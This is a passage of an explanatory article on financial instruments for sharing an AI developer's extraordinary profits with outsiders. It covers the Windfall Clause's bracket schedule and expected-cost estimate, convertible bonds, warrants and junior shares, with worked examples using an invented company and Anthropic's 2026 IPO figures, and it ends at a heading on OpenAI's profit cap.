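# Financial instruments for sharing an AI developer's windfall with outsiders

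## What a windfall is and what claims a company can grant

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) belongs to its shareholders, so any extraordinary profits go to them by default. Under several proposals, before such profits arrive, the developer or a government would create a financial claim on the company that would later pay part of them to people who own no shares. Some of these claims would also give their holders a say in running the company.

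A gain on this scale is called a windfall. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, sets the indicative threshold at an annual pre-tax profit of 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of all countries. GWP in 2018 was about $85.8 trillion, so the threshold was then about $858 billion. The most profitable company that year, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, made about $111 billion, or 0.13% of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1% and considered a windfall unlikely but not implausible.

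They take it seriously because of who would own the gains. Automation may move income from wages to the owners of capital, who are already few. The industry may have room for only one or a handful of firms, and a system that works across many fields would let one company compete in all of them. Economists are far from agreeing on any of this, but the stock market is already concentrated. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a small group of technology companies with large AI businesses, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, accounts for more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500. Anyone with a pension invested in that index owns a small share of these companies, but most of the world's people have no such pension.

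People without shares can still gain through taxes, though tax revenue mainly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it. They can also gain through lower prices if competition forces prices down. Lower prices are less certain when a developer has no close rival, since American antitrust law, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, lets a company charge monopoly prices if it won its position without anticompetitive conduct. The remaining way to gain is through a claim of their own on the company, and most of the possible claims are old ones from corporate finance.

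### Who comes first when a company pays out

Marlow, a small invented company, sells an AI model for reading medical scans. It has sold $30 million of bonds, which are tradable loans. Marlow owes its bondholders interest during the loan and the $30 million at the end, however well or badly the company does. It has also sold preferred shares for $20 million. Its founders and staff hold 100 ordinary shares (common stock, in American usage), which carry votes and a claim on whatever is left after everyone else has been paid.

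Preferred shares fall between the other two. The University of Miami School of Law's *Preferred stock* explains that they are a form of ownership, not a debt. But they usually carry a fixed dividend (a payment to shareholders from company funds) and no vote. Their holders are paid before ordinary shareholders, both when the company pays dividends and if it closes. Marlow may be able to postpone a preferred dividend in a bad year, whereas skipping the interest on its bonds would be a default.

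The order matters most in bankruptcy. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* (2015), a guide from the regulator of American securities markets, all creditors, including bondholders, suppliers and employees, come before the ordinary shareholders, who stand last in line and usually end with nothing. The same order governs a sale in this example. Suppose that Marlow has no other debts, that its preferred shares carry a right to $20 million and no more, and that a buyer takes the whole company:

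| Sale price | Bondholders | Preferred shareholders | 100 ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $25 million | 0 | 0 |
| $45 million | $30 million | $15 million | 0 |
| $150 million | $30 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $30 million | $20 million | $9.95 billion |

The price rises by $9.85 billion between the last two rows, and all of the increase goes to the ordinary shares. A charity that held Marlow's plain bonds would get nothing extra from a windfall. It would need a claim that pays off like an ordinary share when the company does extremely well, even if it pays off differently in other cases.

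Junior shares are one such claim. Marlow could create a class of shares that pays nothing until the ordinary shareholders have received $1 billion, then pays half of everything above that. These shares would pay nothing in the $150 million sale and about $4.5 billion in the $10 billion sale.

### What new shares do to old owners

Most of the other instruments work by creating new shares. This dilutes existing shares, meaning each one represents a smaller portion of the company, so dilution calculations come up throughout the subject.

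Suppose that Marlow's ordinary shares are worth $1 million each, as in the $150 million sale, and that the company issues 25 more. If an investor pays $25 million for them, the founders and staff own 80% of the ordinary shares instead of all of them, but their wealth is unchanged because Marlow has $25 million more in the bank and each share is still worth $1 million. If Marlow gives the 25 shares to a charity, no money comes in. The same $100 million is then divided among 125 shares, each worth $800,000, and the charity's $20 million comes from the founders and staff.

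Adding 25 new shares to 100 existing ones creates a stake of 20%, not 25%. To give away a fraction *f* of itself by issuing new shares, a company with *N* shares must issue *N* × *f* / (1 − *f*). Giving away a tenth of Marlow takes about 11 new shares, and giving away half takes 100. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for public stakes in AI companies, gives the same example: a company with 100 shares cannot just hand over 50, but must create 100 more. Later share issues can dilute the recipient too. If Marlow doubles its share count to raise money, a charity's 20% stake falls to 10% unless its terms protect it.

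An option is a right, without any duty, to buy something at a price fixed in advance, called the exercise price. A warrant is a close relative. The British tax authority's manual, HMRC's *Understanding corporate finance*, draws the line at where the shares come from: an ordinary call option generally gives its holder a right to an existing asset, while the exercise of a warrant normally creates a new one, and so dilutes the existing investors. (The stock options that companies grant to their staff often produce new shares too, so the vocabulary is not tidy.)

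Suppose Marlow grants a charity a warrant for 25 new ordinary shares at $2 million each. In the $150 million sale, the shares are worth $1 million each, so nobody would pay $2 million for them, and the warrant costs the owners nothing. In the $10 billion sale, the charity pays its $50 million, and the $10 billion is divided among 125 shares, or $80 million each. The charity's shares are worth $2 billion, for a gain of $1.95 billion. The old owners get $8 billion instead of the $9.95 billion they would have had without the warrant. If one founder had instead granted an option over 25 of her own shares, there would still be 100 shares, and she alone would have borne the cost.

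Gaps this large between a claim's value when granted and its later value do occur. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the stock options that Facebook granted to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when one valuation put the whole company at $100 million. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013, for a net value before tax of more than $5.3 billion.

A convertible bond is a loan that the holder can exchange for shares. A contingent convertible bond, or CoCo, converts into shares if a stated event occurs. A developer could give a charity a CoCo that converts only if the developer has a windfall.

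### Five questions that tell the instruments apart

Company law leaves the terms of these securities largely open, so their names are a limited guide to how they work. Delaware is the legal home of a large plurality of major American corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*, a company may issue shares with full, limited or no voting powers, and may make their terms depend on outside facts, including "the occurrence of any event", so long as its governing documents set out clearly how those facts affect the shares. It may also issue shares that convert into another class when a specified event happens, as well as rights to acquire new shares. Five questions are therefore more useful than the name for understanding a proposal: what triggers the claim, what it is measured against, whether it pays cash or shares, whether it carries votes, and who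 holds it.

A trigger is the measurable event that makes a contingent claim pay or convert. Shares that a developer gives away today have no trigger, so the recipient owns them whether or not a windfall comes. Other claims take effect only when the company reaches a set level of profit, market value or revenue. That level can be far below any windfall. For example, the Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI and related businesses. The trigger largely determines the expected cost to the owners, which is the cost if the event happens multiplied by its probability. An obligation with a lower trigger is more likely to take effect, so its expected cost is higher.

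Claims also differ in what they are measured against. A fixed sum in dollars shrinks relative to the world economy as the economy grows, whereas a percentage of GWP keeps pace. A claim can also follow the company's market capitalization, the price of one share times the number of shares. O'Keefe and colleagues considered this promising because managers can hardly push the share price down without upsetting shareholders, but they noted that a company might then have to pay in a year without profits. OpenAI's 2019 structure measured returns against each investor's own investment, and first-round investors could earn up to one hundred times what they had put in.

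A claim holder's priority for payment depends on whether the claim pays in cash or in shares. If Marlow owes a charity cash under a binding contract, the charity is a creditor that ranks ahead of every shareholder, and Marlow has to find the money. If Marlow pays in new shares, no cash leaves the company, but issuing them dilutes the existing owners' stakes. The charity then ranks behind all creditors, and it receives money only when Marlow pays a dividend or somebody buys the shares.

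An AI developer could give outsiders a large share of its profits without giving them any votes. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sharing the profits of AI from sharing decisions about it, and notes that people often use one word for both. Companies routinely separate the two. According to *DGCL Sec. 151*, a legal teaching text from Open Casebook, Facebook, Google and Twitter issued shares with ten votes each to their founders, while the public got shares with one vote or none.

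Finally, who benefits depends on who holds the claim. A charity or trust with a global mandate can spend anywhere. A public wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of investments, would ordinarily serve one country's citizens. If the shares it holds carry votes, someone in or near government has to cast them.

The table sets out the main instruments by these questions. The entries describe typical versions, and most of them could take other terms.

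| Instrument | Trigger | Measured against | Pays | Votes | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash pledge (Windfall Clause) | Annual profit above a set level | GWP | Cash | None | Charity, trust or other distributor |
| Contingent convertible bond | Windfall profit or market value | GWP or a stated market value | Shares, on conversion | None as a bond; afterwards those of the share class | Charity or trust |
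| Warrant | Share value above the exercise price, plus any event in the terms | Exercise price | New shares, on exercise | None before exercise; afterwards those of the share class | Charity, trust or public fund |
| Junior shares | Other owners have received a stated amount | That amount | Dividends and sale proceeds | As the terms provide, often none | Charity, trust or public fund |
| Donated nonvoting shares | None | A fraction of the company | Shares, at once | None | Public wealth fund or charity |
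| Compulsory transfer (Sanders bill) | AI receipts above $200 million a year | Half of each class of shares | New shares | Those of each class | Fund in the U.S. Treasury; a seven-member commission votes |
| Ordinary tax and investing | Taxable profit or gain; a purchase by the fund | Taxable income; market price | Cash from tax; shares from purchases | Those of any shares the fund buys | Government or public wealth fund |

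### The rival positions

Under a contractual pledge, developers would commit, while a windfall is still remote, to giving away a rising share of their profits if one occurs. With contingent shares, a company would issue bonds, warrants or junior stock that become valuable to outsiders only if a windfall occurs. With donated stakes, developers would hand over shares in advance, perhaps to something like the Public Wealth Fund that OpenAI proposed in 2026. The Decoder reported that OpenAI left open how that fund would be financed. Supporters of compulsory transfer, including Sanders, want Congress to take the shares by law, along with their voting rights. Others would rely on governments taxing AI profits as they tax other profits and on public funds buying shares at the market price.

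These camps overlap. O'Keefe and colleagues did not intend their pledge to replace taxation, and OpenAI's proposals include both the fund and higher taxes on capital gains at the top. Governments have also begun to invest in AI companies while the debate continues. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United Kingdom launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups.

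## Cash payments tied to profits as a share of world output

A developer that signs a Windfall Clause promises that in any year when its profits reach a set share of gross world product, it will pay cash to an outside body. In other years it pays nothing. The outside body, which O'Keefe and colleagues call the distributor, spends the money or passes it on.

### The case for an early promise

The main argument for the Clause is that a company can benefit from the day it signs, while payment may not fall due for decades, if ever. A company with a one in a hundred chance of a windfall gives up, on average, a hundredth of what it promises. O'Keefe and colleagues expect goodwill from customers, easier recruitment and a lower risk that governments will seize the company or tax it punitively. On recruitment, they cite Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang, who found that companies with a strong reputation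 for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than companies with a poor one. That is a correlation, and it is unclear whether AI researchers would accept lower pay in return for a promise that may never cost their employer anything.

The argument that governments would tax the windfall anyway is harder to dismiss. If one company's profits reached a percent or two of world output while large numbers of people lost their jobs, its shareholders could hardly expect to keep everything. To the extent that the Clause only replaces such a tax, it costs them nothing extra.

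A plan to share a windfall can fail if nobody has agreed to it before the money arrives. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. Worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs in 1946 for social welfare in the colony. The governor declined to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the episode as a precedent for sharing a windfall, but it illustrates the risk of waiting at least as well.

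The Clause also needs no legislation. Its supporters have to persuade individual companies, while supporters of a new tax have to persuade a political majority, as O'Keefe and colleagues write in a shorter version of their report. A tax that fails to pass before a windfall may be harder to pass afterwards, when the company has enormous sums to spend on lobbying. Public anger could instead make it easier, and the full report concedes that nobody can predict which effect would be stronger.

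The distributor can spend in any country, including those with no successful AI company to tax. It could pay for malaria prevention or deworming, which the charity evaluator GiveWell rated as more cost-effective than cash grants. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether to divide the money equally among states, by population, or with more for the poor. They would also let a well-designed and widely accepted global tax replace the Clause, and suggest that an independent body judge whether a tax qualifies.

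### The schedule

O’Keefe and colleagues offer an example schedule to show that a workable one is possible. As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the slice of pre-tax profit within its bracket. The last column converts the brackets to dollars using a 2026 GWP of $123.6 trillion, taken from Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses International Monetary Fund projections.

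| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Share of that slice owed | Slice at 2026 GWP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $124 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $124 billion to $1.24 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.24 trillion to $12.4 trillion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | Above $12.4 trillion |

A company whose profits equal 2% of GWP owes nothing on the first 0.1%. On the next 0.9% it owes one hundredth, which is 0.009% of GWP, and on the remaining 1% it owes a fifth, which is 0.2% of GWP. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or a little over a tenth of the company's profits.

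The other example in the report is in dollars. A company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars, with GWP from an OECD forecast). The company then owes:

- nothing on its first $268 billion of profit;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the last $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

The bill comes to $488.12 billion for the year, more than the $428 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2018.

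The same method gives these results at the 2026 level of GWP:

| Profit as a share of GWP | Annual profit | Owed | Owed as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $124 billion | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5% | $618 billion | $4.9 billion | 0.8% |
| 1% | $1.24 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.47 trillion | $258 billion | 10.5% |
| 5% | $6.18 trillion | $1.0 trillion | 16.2% |
| 10% | $12.4 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18.1% |

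The 1% rate is about the share of pre-tax earnings that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is just under the American corporate tax rate of 21%. A company with a windfall would therefore face something like a second corporate tax, though the combined amount depends on whether it can deduct the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that any company will reach the 50% bracket. Even with a profit margin of 20%, a company would need revenue equal to half of world output to get there.

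One of their criteria is that a schedule should raise enough to address the problems that motivate it. Whether this one does depends on how the distributor spends the money. Divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, the $258 billion in the 2% row comes to about $31 each per year. That would not replace anyone's wages, but the full $258 billion could do a great deal if the distributor spent it on the poorest people or on public health.

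### Why brackets, and why GWP

O'Keefe and colleagues also want higher profits always to leave a signatory better off. A simpler clause could fail this test. Suppose a company owed 10% of all its profit once that profit passed 1% of GWP. At the 2026 level, a company with a profit of $1.23 trillion would owe nothing, and one with $1.24 trillion would owe $124 billion. A company at the threshold would have to earn another $137 billion before its owners gained anything. Its managers would have a reason to keep profits below the threshold, for instance by spending more.

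Brackets remove the jump in the total owed, though the rate on additional profit still rises from 1% to 20% at the threshold. A company with profits of exactly 1% of GWP owes $11 billion, and if it earns another $10 billion, it owes $2 billion more. At any level of profit, the company keeps at least half of every extra dollar before tax. Brackets therefore reduce the incentive to understate profits, but that incentive is still stronger above 1% than below.

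The 1% bracket serves a different purpose. The company pays small sums before a windfall so that it gets used to paying, the distributor builds an organization while the stakes are low, and a court later has evidence that the company meant to be bound. O'Keefe and colleagues thought it unlikely that a company would jump quickly from paying nothing to paying 20%. But a company crosses the whole 1% bracket when its profit grows tenfold, and AI companies can grow very fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, increased its quarterly revenue twelvefold in the year to September 2026. That figure is for revenue rather than profit, and growth from a small base is easier, but the practice period could still be short.

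O'Keefe and colleagues set the thresholds as shares of GWP rather than in dollars because an AI windfall might come during a period of very rapid economic growth, when a profit that now seems astonishing could become fairly ordinary. Even normal growth and inflation raise the thresholds' dollar value appreciably within a few years. Saudi Aramco's $111 billion profit in 2018 was above that year's 0.1% threshold of $86 billion, so the company would have owed about $250 million under the schedule. A company with the same profit in 2026 would be below the threshold and owe nothing.

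Because the Clause is indexed to GWP, it responds to a company's share of world output, however rich the company is in absolute terms. It therefore largely misses a windfall spread over several companies. One company that earned 9% of GWP would owe about $2 trillion at the 2026 level. Ten companies that earned 0.9% each would make the same total profit but owe about $99 billion between them, a twentieth as much. This fits the concern about concentrated wealth behind the Clause, but it would do little for people who lost their jobs to the ten companies' products. The contract also has to count the profits of a signatory's subsidiaries, because otherwise a company could split its earnings among them and keep each one under the threshold.

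The contract would also have to name a body, such as the World Bank, whose estimate of GWP would be binding. GWP in dollars depends on exchange rates as well as output, so a stronger dollar would slightly lower the thresholds.

### What the promise costs when a company makes it

The claim that the promise is cheap rests on an estimate by O'Keefe and colleagues. They imagine a company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and otherwise never owes anything. If the windfall comes, the company pays $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounting those payments at 10% a year, roughly the return investors require from internet software companies, gives a present cost of $64.934 billion. Multiplying that by the 1% probability gives an expected cost of $649 million.

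The usual calculation gives a higher figure. At a 10% discount rate, an endless stream of $488.12 billion a year is worth $4.88 trillion one year before the first payment. Discounted to 2019, that is about $108 billion if payments start in 2060, or about $98 billion if they start in 2061. The expected cost is then $0.98 billion to $1.08 billion, half to two-thirds more than the published figure.

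The formula in the full report explains the difference. O'Keefe and colleagues multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas standard discounting at 10% divides by 1.1. Multiplying by 0.9 is the same as discounting at about 11.1%, and over 41 years the small difference in rates produces a large difference in value.

The correction does not change the conclusion much. O'Keefe and colleagues compare their $649 million with the $414 million (in 2010 dollars) that the drug company Gilead Sciences, the most generous corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. They say the Clause would cost only 60% more. With standard discounting, it would cost about two and a half times as much as Gilead's donations. But Gilead's figure covers one year of giving, while the Clause estimate covers all future years. If Gilead gave $414 million every year forever, the present cost at the same 10% discount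 rate would be about $4.1 billion, well above that of the Clause.

The probability and the date matter far more. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar due in 41 years is worth two cents today, so a distant obligation looks cheap almost regardless of its size. Suppose instead that a company signs now and might earn 2% of GWP every year starting ten years from now. Holding GWP at its 2026 level, it would then owe $258 billion a year. The expected present cost is about $11 billion if the chance of such earnings is 1%, and about $110 billion if it is 10%. A board that could approve the $649 million promise as public relations could hardly justify a $110 billion one that way.

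O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and call the project time-sensitive. They also suggest that a company with better prospects might commit to a smaller share to keep the expected cost down. In response to the worry that signing would look like boasting, they argue that managers have duties to shareholders and so should be less willing to sign the more likely a windfall is. A signature is therefore some evidence that the company does not expect a windfall soon. But if so, the Clause may attract mainly the companies that are least likely to pay under it, unless all companies sign while their prospects are still unclear.

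The estimate also raises the question of how a promise that costs so little can be worth much to the public. O'Keefe and colleagues reply in part that shareholders should heavily discount money far in the future, but the public should not discount a lasting harm, such as an extreme concentration of power, in the same way. They add that people may worry less about AI if they know the promise exists, even if it never leads to a payment. The point about discounting seems sound, but reassurance is a weaker benefit because it depends on people believing that the company will pay.

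### How far AI developers are from the thresholds

Anthropic published its accounts in the autumn of 2026, before first selling shares to the general public in an initial public offering (IPO). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, resulting in an operating loss of $567 million, compared with an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

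Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, or 0.055% of GWP. Even if all of that were profit, Anthropic would owe nothing under the schedule. Its operating margin was 15% by the company's preferred measure, which excludes share-based pay and some charitable charges. At that margin, it would need annual revenue of about $820 billion to reach the 0.1% threshold and about $8.2 trillion to reach 1%.

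Those figures are remote, though perhaps less so than in another industry. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, a pace that would bring it to an annual rate of 1% of GWP in about two years if it continued. This projection is weak, because growth had already slowed from 144% the quarter before and the Clause is based on profit, not revenue. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A company can have good business reasons to spend everything it earns, and while it does, it will not meet a profit trigger.

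Anthropic's owners have meanwhile become much richer. In July 2026, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, reported a value of $1.2 trillion, based on private trades in existing shares. In November the company sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The price was $97.17 at the end of the first day of trading, for a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Some of the increase since July is cash that new investors paid in. The first day's rise brought in no new cash but made the company's shares worth about $250 billion more than at the offer price, and a signatory in Anthropic's position would have owed nothing on that gain.

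The rise in value even reduced reported profit. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, and Nolan attributes most of it to an accounting charge on its convertible notes, which are debt that can convert into shares. As the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the company records the increase as a loss although no cash leaves it. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion over the first nine months of the year, including a $94 billion accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. A clause based on income before tax in the company's financial statements would normally include charges like these. Its drafters might do better to use operating profit or list the items to exclude.

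A high share price does not mean that investors expect a windfall as the Clause defines it. At the same 10% discount rate and with no profit growth, a company worth $1.75 trillion has to earn $175 billion a year. That is 0.14% of GWP, and the company would owe about $500 million a year, or 0.3% of its profit. Steady profits of 1% of GWP would make a company worth about $12.4 trillion, more than twice the $5.1 trillion value of Apple, the most valuable company at the time of the IPO. AI developers could therefore earn enough to justify their present share prices, and make their shareholders several trillion dollars richer, without ever paying at the 20% rate.

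### Market value in place of profit

A clause based on market value would apply to these gains much earlier, but as O'Keefe and colleagues warned, a company might owe money in a year without profits. Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading was $1.75 trillion, or 1.4% of GWP. If the brackets of the illustrative schedule applied to market value, Anthropic would owe about $114 billion, more than three times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit to run the business, and the payment would have used up most of it.

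A clause based on market value would need much higher thresholds or much lower rates than one based on profit, because profit is an amount per year, whereas market value reflects all the profits that investors expect in the future. An annual charge would also fall on the same value every year, even if the price did not change. A clause could avoid this by charging only the increase above the highest value on which the company had already paid.

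Share prices are also volatile. Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion when its shares opened at $111.50, and about $260 billion less when they closed that day. At a rate of 20%, that difference would change the bill by $52 billion. A commentator quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) attributed the swings partly to "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits. Averaging the price over a year or more would help, but a company might still pay based on boom prices and get no refund after a crash.

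A private company may have no reliable price. Dina valued OpenAI at $908 billion in July, again from private trades, and warned that almost nobody was willing to sell Anthropic's shares at the price that implied a $1.2 trillion valuation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI was seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, a reduced target. A clause that relied on such figures would lead to disputes over which one to use. The shortage of cash is easier to deal with, because a company whose shares have risen can pay in shares.

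## Bonds, warrants and junior shares that pay only after a windfall

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest a version of the Windfall Clause that pays in shares. A developer would promise to issue a certain number of new shares to a nonprofit if the developer's profits or market value passed a set level. One way to do this is to give the nonprofit a contingent convertible bond (CoCo) today that would convert into shares if a windfall occurred.

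### A bond that converts on good news

Suppose a developer with 100 million shares gives a charity a bond that converts into 25 million new ones. Before the trigger, the charity is a creditor and gets whatever interest and repayment the bond provides, which could be next to nothing, since the charity lent no money. After conversion, the charity owns 25 million of 125 million shares, or 20%. If the company is worth $12 trillion at that point, conversion reduces the value of each share from $120,000 to $96,000, and the charity's shares are worth $2.4 trillion.

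Banks also issue CoCos, but theirs convert into shares, or lose some or all of their face value, when the bank is in trouble, usually because its capital has fallen below a set percentage of its risk-weighted assets. This is meant to rescue the bank by cancelling debt. Investors accept the risk in return for a high interest rate, and they can lose everything, as holders of Credit Suisse's CoCos did in 2023. Converting a windfall CoCo does not help the company, because the debt it cancels is tiny compared with the shares it creates, but it is the best outcome for the holder. A windfall CoCo is more like the shares that companies promise executives for meeting a target, so experience with bank CoCos is only a loose guide to how it would work.

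A 20% conversion is also much more generous than the illustrative cash schedule, under which a company with profits of exactly 1% of gross world product (GWP) owes about $11 billion for the year. If the same company paid corporate tax at 21% and distributed the rest, a charity with 20% of the shares would receive about $195 billion a year. One windfall year is enough to convert the bond, and the charity then keeps its shares however far profits fall afterwards. A cautious company would probably offer fewer shares and base the test on average profits over several years.

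Delaware law complicates a very large conversion. O'Keefe and colleagues expect courts to scrutinize the arrangement closely if the new shares would give the charity control of the company. Under the 1986 *Revlon* decision, directors who hand over control must try to get the highest price for it, and the charity would be paying nothing. The company could avoid the problem by keeping the charity's stake below a majority or by making the new shares nonvoting. It could also pay extra interest in windfall years instead of issuing shares, though such a bond would amount to a cash pledge.

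### Conversion in steps

Now suppose the trigger is a market value of $10 trillion. At $9.9 trillion, the existing owners have all of it. At $10 trillion the bond converts, and they have $8 trillion. The company has to grow to almost $12.4 trillion before they are as well off as they were just below the trigger.

Shareholders could avoid a trigger based on market value fairly easily by having the company pay them a large dividend. A dividend of $1 trillion lowers the company's market value by about $1 trillion and, before tax, leaves its shareholders no poorer. Dividends do not reduce profits, so a company with a profit trigger would have to spend more to avoid it.

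Conversion in steps weakens the incentive. Suppose that the charity holds five bonds, each convertible into 5 million shares, with triggers at $10, $11, $12, $13 and $14 trillion. The old owners' wealth then changes as follows:

| Company value | Owners' wealth with one trigger | Owners' wealth with five triggers |
|---|---|---|
| $9.9 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $9.9 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8.0 trillion | $9.5 trillion |
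| $11 trillion | $8.8 trillion | $10.0 trillion |
| $12 trillion | $9.6 trillion | $10.4 trillion |
| $13 trillion | $10.4 trillion | $10.8 trillion |
| $14 trillion | $11.2 trillion | $11.2 trillion |

The owners still lose a little under $0.5 trillion at each trigger, but they would lose $2 trillion at once if there were only one. More and smaller steps would shrink each loss further. But even with the steps, the owners keep only about $1.2 trillion of the $4 trillion increase as the company grows from just under $10 trillion to $14 trillion. Spreading the triggers over a wider range would let them keep more.

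With a trigger based on the share price, investors can be wrong whether or not they expect conversion. Suppose that the single bond converts if the shares trade at $100,000 or more on a fixed day, and that the business is worth $11 trillion. If investors expect no conversion, they will pay $110,000 a share, and the bond will convert. If they expect conversion, they will divide the $11 trillion by 125 million shares and pay only $88,000, and the bond will not convert. The same problem arises for any business value from $10 trillion up to $12.5 trillion. It happens because the amount the charity receives jumps at the threshold, so a claim that starts from zero there avoids it.

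### Junior shares

After the 2020 report came out, its lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, passed on feedback that the best option was probably to issue very junior shares at signing, when they would be worth little, and hold them in trust. He was responding to the worry that a pledge would deter new investors, but junior shares also remove the jump at the trigger.

Let *V* be the value of the company, *H* the hurdle that it has to pass, and *s* the recipient's share of any value above the hurdle. The junior shares are then worth

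*s* × max(0, *V* − *H*)

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers, so the claim never falls below zero. With *s* at 20% and *H* at $10 trillion, the shares pay nothing if the company is worth $8 trillion. If it is worth $12 trillion, they pay a fifth of the $2 trillion above the hurdle, or $0.4 trillion. The CoCo would give the charity $2.4 trillion in the same case, because it also takes a fifth of the first $10 trillion. With junior shares, the other owners keep 80 cents of every extra dollar above the hurdle, so they always gain when the company grows.

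A warrant can produce exactly the same payoff. Suppose the charity has a warrant to buy 25 million new shares at $100,000 each, the share price when the company is worth $10 trillion. If the company is worth $12 trillion when the charity exercises the warrant, the charity pays in $2.5 trillion, which raises the company's value to $14.5 trillion. The charity then owns 20% of the company, worth $2.9 trillion, so it gains $0.4 trillion.

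No charity has $2.5 trillion to exercise its warrant, but a warrant can let its holder give up some of the shares instead of paying cash. The chipmaker AMD granted OpenAI a warrant with this feature as part of a supply deal. Under AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025), a holder who pays no cash receives *Y* × (*A* − *B*) / *A* shares, where *Y* is the number of shares the warrant covers, *A* the market price and *B* the exercise price. In the $12 trillion example, the share price after dilution is $116,000, so the charity would get about 3.4 million shares, worth the same $0.4 trillion, without paying cash.

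Warrants and junior shares differ mainly in what happens before the payoff. A warrant usually expires on a set date, and its holder is not yet a shareholder. OpenAI, for instance, cannot vote or receive dividends on the AMD shares until it exercises its warrant. Junior shares can last as long as the company does. The trust owns them from the day of signing, so the company does not have to hand anything over later, when the gift has become expensive and the managers who made it may be gone.

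A practical difficulty with junior shares is that *V* is easy to know only when someone buys the whole company. Their terms could instead count the money that ordinary shareholders have received, but a company that paid out $600 billion a year would need almost 17 years to reach a $10 trillion hurdle. A listed company could let the trust exchange its junior shares for ordinary ones, using an average market price. The hurdle could rise with GWP, like the thresholds in the cash schedule.

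### Protecting a claim that may wait for decades

Owners who dislike the claim have many years to weaken it, and ordinary business decisions can weaken it by accident. Suppose a company worth $12 trillion pays its ordinary shareholders $3 trillion through dividends or share buybacks. The company's value falls to $9 trillion, and the value of junior shares with a $10 trillion hurdle falls from $0.4 trillion to nothing.

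The error can also favor the recipient. If a company worth $9 trillion sells $3 trillion of new shares, it is then worth $12 trillion, and the junior shares gain $0.4 trillion although the business has not become more valuable. Lowering the hurdle by whatever the company pays out to shareholders and raising it by whatever new investors put in corrects both errors.

A warrant for a fixed number of shares needs different terms. When a company sells new shares at a fair price, the holder's percentage falls, but the warrant does not lose value. OpenAI reported that recent funding rounds reduced Microsoft's stake in its for-profit business from 32.5% to about 27%. The holder does lose if the company sells new shares below a fair price or splits its shares. If a company divides each share into ten, the price falls to about a tenth, and a warrant with an unchanged exercise price could become worthless.

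AMD agreed to adjust the number of shares under OpenAI's warrant and the exercise price after a stock split or a dividend. For example, a cash dividend worth a tenth of the share price increases the number of shares by a ninth. The warrant has no similar adjustment for ordinary share sales or buybacks. That matters little to OpenAI, which can buy at one cent a share and so holds something close to a full share, but it could matter a good deal to a charity whose exercise price is far above today's market price.

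A share buyback at a fair price reduces a company's total market value but leaves its share price roughly unchanged. A company could therefore use buybacks to stay below a trigger based on market value, but not one based on share price.

Mergers are the hardest event to provide for. Suppose a larger company buys the developer for $2 trillion, before it reaches the $10 trillion hurdle, and then earns a windfall from the developer's technology. Junior shares with a claim only on the sale price would get nothing. The terms could require the buyer to take over the claim, with a new hurdle for the combined company. Alternatively, they could require the buyer to pay an independent valuer's estimate of what the claim was worth at the time of the sale.

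The owners might also move the models and staff into a new company that they own and leave the trust with a claim on an empty one. AMD's warrant guards against this sort of maneuver with a general promise that the company will not use a merger, a transfer of assets, an issue of shares or any other voluntary action to avoid its obligations, and will act in good faith to protect the holder's rights. A general promise covers tricks nobody foresaw, but a court has to decide what it means in each case. Specific rules for the hurdle and for mergers would leave less to argue about.

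### OpenAI's profit cap

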